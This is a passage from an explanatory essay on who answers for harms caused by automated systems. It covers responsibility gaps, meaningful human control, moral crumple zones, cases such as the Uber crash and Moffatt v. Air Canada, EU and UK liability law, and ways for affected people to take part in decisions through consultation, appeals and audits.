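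Responsibility can also be assigned in advance. Johnson and Noorman recommend assigning it early in development, before design decisions rule out some ways of dividing it. For a robot that finds its own way around a hospital, they would make engineers responsible for testing, buyers for checking that it suits the hospital's procedures, and managers for training the staff. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and suggest "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees beforehand to answer for whatever a machine does.

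Agreeing beforehand to take the blame removes some of the unfairness that worries Sparrow, since nobody is surprised by it. But a company could pay someone to accept responsibility for its machines and then ignore her. The agreement protects other people only if she can refuse to deploy a machine and can stop it later.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which every option fails to meet a real obligation. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People can deny that such a choice is tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or pass it to someone else. Passing it to a machine may do less harm than passing it to a colleague, who would then have to live with the guilt. Danaher says only that this is sometimes justified, and adds that some systems increase the burden.

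Someone still has to decide what the ventilator program should count, so part of the tragic choice moves from the ward to a committee. This may be an improvement if the committee has time to think and can share the burden. But Danaher's argument doesn't apply to a bank that blocks honest payments to save money, because that choice is selfish rather than tragic. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, he is concerned more with moral responsibility than with legal liability. A government could compensate a patient's family without blaming anyone.

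According to Danaher's summary, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if people can trace responsibility to a human, someone is responsible, and if they can't, they are mistaken to demand someone to blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, see much of this debate as continuing older disagreements about responsibility, including what resentment and blame are for.

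### Tracking and tracing

If responsibility depends on control, designers need to know what kind of control is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions, and merely having a person in the loop meets neither. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that people can always trace what the system does back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

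Knight Capital's order router failed both tests. Knight wanted it to stop once a customer's order was complete, but it kept sending orders from one server, so it did not track Knight's reasons or the state of the market.

Investigators could trace the failure to the technician who missed that server when installing new software. But a log that identifies him doesn't establish meaningful control, because the person it identifies must have been able to understand the danger, and nothing suggests that he knew what the old code on that server would do. The managers who let staff install trading software without a second check are better candidates, although they may not have known about the old code either. The firm had therefore lost meaningful control of the router before trading opened.

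Tracking also depends on whose reasons count. A program that blocks payments at a score of 60 responds well to the bank's reasons, and the bank can easily name the manager who chose the number. The program could meet both conditions and still treat customers badly. Meaningful human control means control by the people who run the system, so it can't resolve conflicts between their interests and everyone else's.

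### The moral crumple zone

Knight's technician would have been easy to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, names this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they could hardly control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

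One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made serious mistakes while relying on misleading instruments.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking for automated driving and had reduced the staff in each test car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years'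 probation.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But people are very bad at passive monitoring, and Uber had designed a job that consisted of little else. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, criticised the company for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their declining attention. The criminal case was against Vasquez alone and did not address the company's decisions.

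A law that requires a human overseer can create a moral crumple zone in every organisation that obeys it. A lender that has one clerk check 800 automated refusals a day can blame her for any mistake she misses, as the online marketplace could blame its hurried reviewers. To prevent this, the law should keep the lender liable even when the overseer makes a mistake, and require the lender to show that she had the time, information and authority to do the job.

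Gaube and colleagues add that oversight usually has to be shared among several people, such as an operator who checks single outputs, developers who look for trends, and a compliance officer who can require the developers to retrain the system. Each needs a clearly assigned task. Overseers should answer only for what they have the power to control, so a clerk may answer for not reading a file but shouldn't answer for how many files she was given.

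### Duties to prevent harm: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides oversight between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

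These duties would help the clerk, because they fall on her employer and the supplier. But neither article specifies how many errors an overseer should catch. A lender could appoint someone with a certificate and the formal power to overrule the program without ever finding out whether that person notices the program's errors.

The duties also don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law delayed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and running power grids, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

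Some important systems will remain outside these rules even then. The Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for software that detects financial fraud, so the card-blocking program is probably exempt. The Act also doesn't cover programs that only apply rules written by people, so it might not cover another Robodebt. Someone harmed by a high-risk system can complain to a regulator and in many cases ask for an explanation of the decision, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

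### Who pays for faulty software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for a limited range of harms. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume the defect or its role in the harm if that is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

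For compensation, this largely solves the problem Matthias raised. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn after sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't avoid liability just because the defect appeared later. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

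The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for their work. If the pharmacy program misplaces a decimal point and a patient is poisoned, she can claim against its manufacturer. The nurse whom a lender wrongly refused can't claim, because she has lost only money and opportunity. The Directive also doesn't cover discrimination or breaches of privacy. It applies to manufacturers and others who supply products, so a hospital that used sound software badly would be liable under other law, and usually only if the patient could prove carelessness. The European Commission had proposed a separate law to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

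Ordinary law can fill part of this gap when the deployer deals directly with a customer. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could book at full price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, as it stated on another page of its website. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

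The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rejected the idea that a company can treat its software as a separate party. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who had relied on false information. Someone who is harmed by an agent but never dealt with its owner would need a different legal argument. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the conversation, without which he might have had trouble proving what the chatbot told him.

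Even a good legal claim may not be worth making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has to identify the responsible company, prove what it did, find a court that will hear the case, and get the judgment enforced. Few people would do this over one blocked payment. In the bank's case, 5,000 customers a day lose a total of $100,000, and probably none of them sues.

### When the car is driving

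A 2017 report for the German transport ministry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, said that accountability for automated driving should move from motorists to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that make the relevant decisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts much of this idea into law. A car can qualify as self-driving only if a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how the car drives. The Act's aim is for such cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

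The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but she must still insure it and take over if it gives her a proper warning. If she ignores the warning, she loses that protection. This is a sensible way to avoid a moral crumple zone, because her duty to take over begins only when she has had a fair chance to act. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

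Under the Act, if a self-driving car kills a cyclist through a mistake that would put a human driver in prison, possibly nobody has committed a crime. The regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and hiding safety information is a criminal offence. This treats the death much like an aviation accident, where finding the cause matters more than finding a culprit. The cyclist's family may understandably feel that a fine is not enough.

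This protection doesn't cover ordinary driver assistance. A car may steer and brake for an hour at a time, but unless the government has authorised it as self-driving, the person at the wheel answers for everything it does. The Act therefore doesn't help the drivers most at risk of becoming a moral crumple zone. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to introduce the main scheme in the second half of 2027.

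### How affected people can share in the decision

These laws mostly deal with the company and the person it has harmed. They give cardholders, applicants and claimants little say in setting the limits. There are four main ways to give them a say.

| Method | When people have a say | Who has to do the work | Whom a success helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before the system starts | The deployer and the people it asks | Everyone, if the deployer listens |
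| Published impact assessment | Usually before it starts | The deployer, then anyone who reads it | Everyone, if a reader can force a change |
| Appeal | After a decision | The person who has been harmed | Often only that person |
| Outside audit | Before or during use | Specialists with access to the system | Everyone, if the results have consequences |

Consultation failed in England in 2020. After the pandemic closed schools, the exams regulator, Ofqual, consulted on how to award grades without exams and received more than 12,000 responses. Its statistical model then lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, and after four days of protest the government abandoned the results. People had been able to comment on the principles, but students couldn't see how the model would affect their own grades. Testing it on the previous year's students and publishing the results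 for each school would have given them more useful information to respond to.

People can do better when they help make the rule. *WeBuildAI* (Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a Pittsburgh charity that had to decide which organisations should receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose, and the models then voted on each donation. In tests on past donations, this method sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers travel much further. The project was small, and its participants largely shared a goal. A bank and its customers have less of a shared goal, so customers would need votes on the threshold, not just an invitation to comment.

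Impact assessments are useful only if organisations complete them and somebody acts on them. Canada has required federal departments to publish theirs since 2020. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden at Western University listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government, but departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of the tools may not have needed one, because the requirement covers only systems that make or support certain decisions. But a citizen who finds no assessment for a tool can't tell whether it was exempt or the department ignored the rule.

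Appeals can correct a large share of the decisions that people challenge. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that private Medicare plans, which insure mainly older people, fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers changed 81.7% of those. Many of the other 2.8 million refusals were probably wrong, though not necessarily most, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An insurer that changes refusals only on appeal still saves money on everyone who doesn't appeal. The figures cover refusals by staff as well as software.

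Robodebt's bad rule stayed in use despite successful appeals against it. To prevent this in health insurance, a regulator could require an insurer to re-examine every similar refusal once more than, say, half of the appeals against a rule succeed. The insurer would then have a reason to fix the rule before patients complained.

The evidence on outside audits is mixed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, and from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which weren't in the first audit, had error rates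 of 31.4% and 22.5%. The comparison suggests that public embarrassment made the three companies act faster, though it wasn't a controlled experiment.

New York City has had much less success with its law. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools have had to pay for an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audits. The law lets each employer judge whether its tool has enough influence to be covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The city also enforced the law weakly. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while his auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

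Buolamwini and Gebru chose what to test, named the companies and didn't depend on them for payment. They also needed no special permission to use the programs. Nobody outside a bank can test its fraud program this way, so a regulator would have to obtain the records. The regulator could publish each bank's rate of wrongly blocked payments every three months, after checking a random sample of blocks with the affected customers. Customers could then compare banks, and a bank that had chosen a threshold of 60 would have to explain why it blocked three times as many legitimate payments as its competitors.
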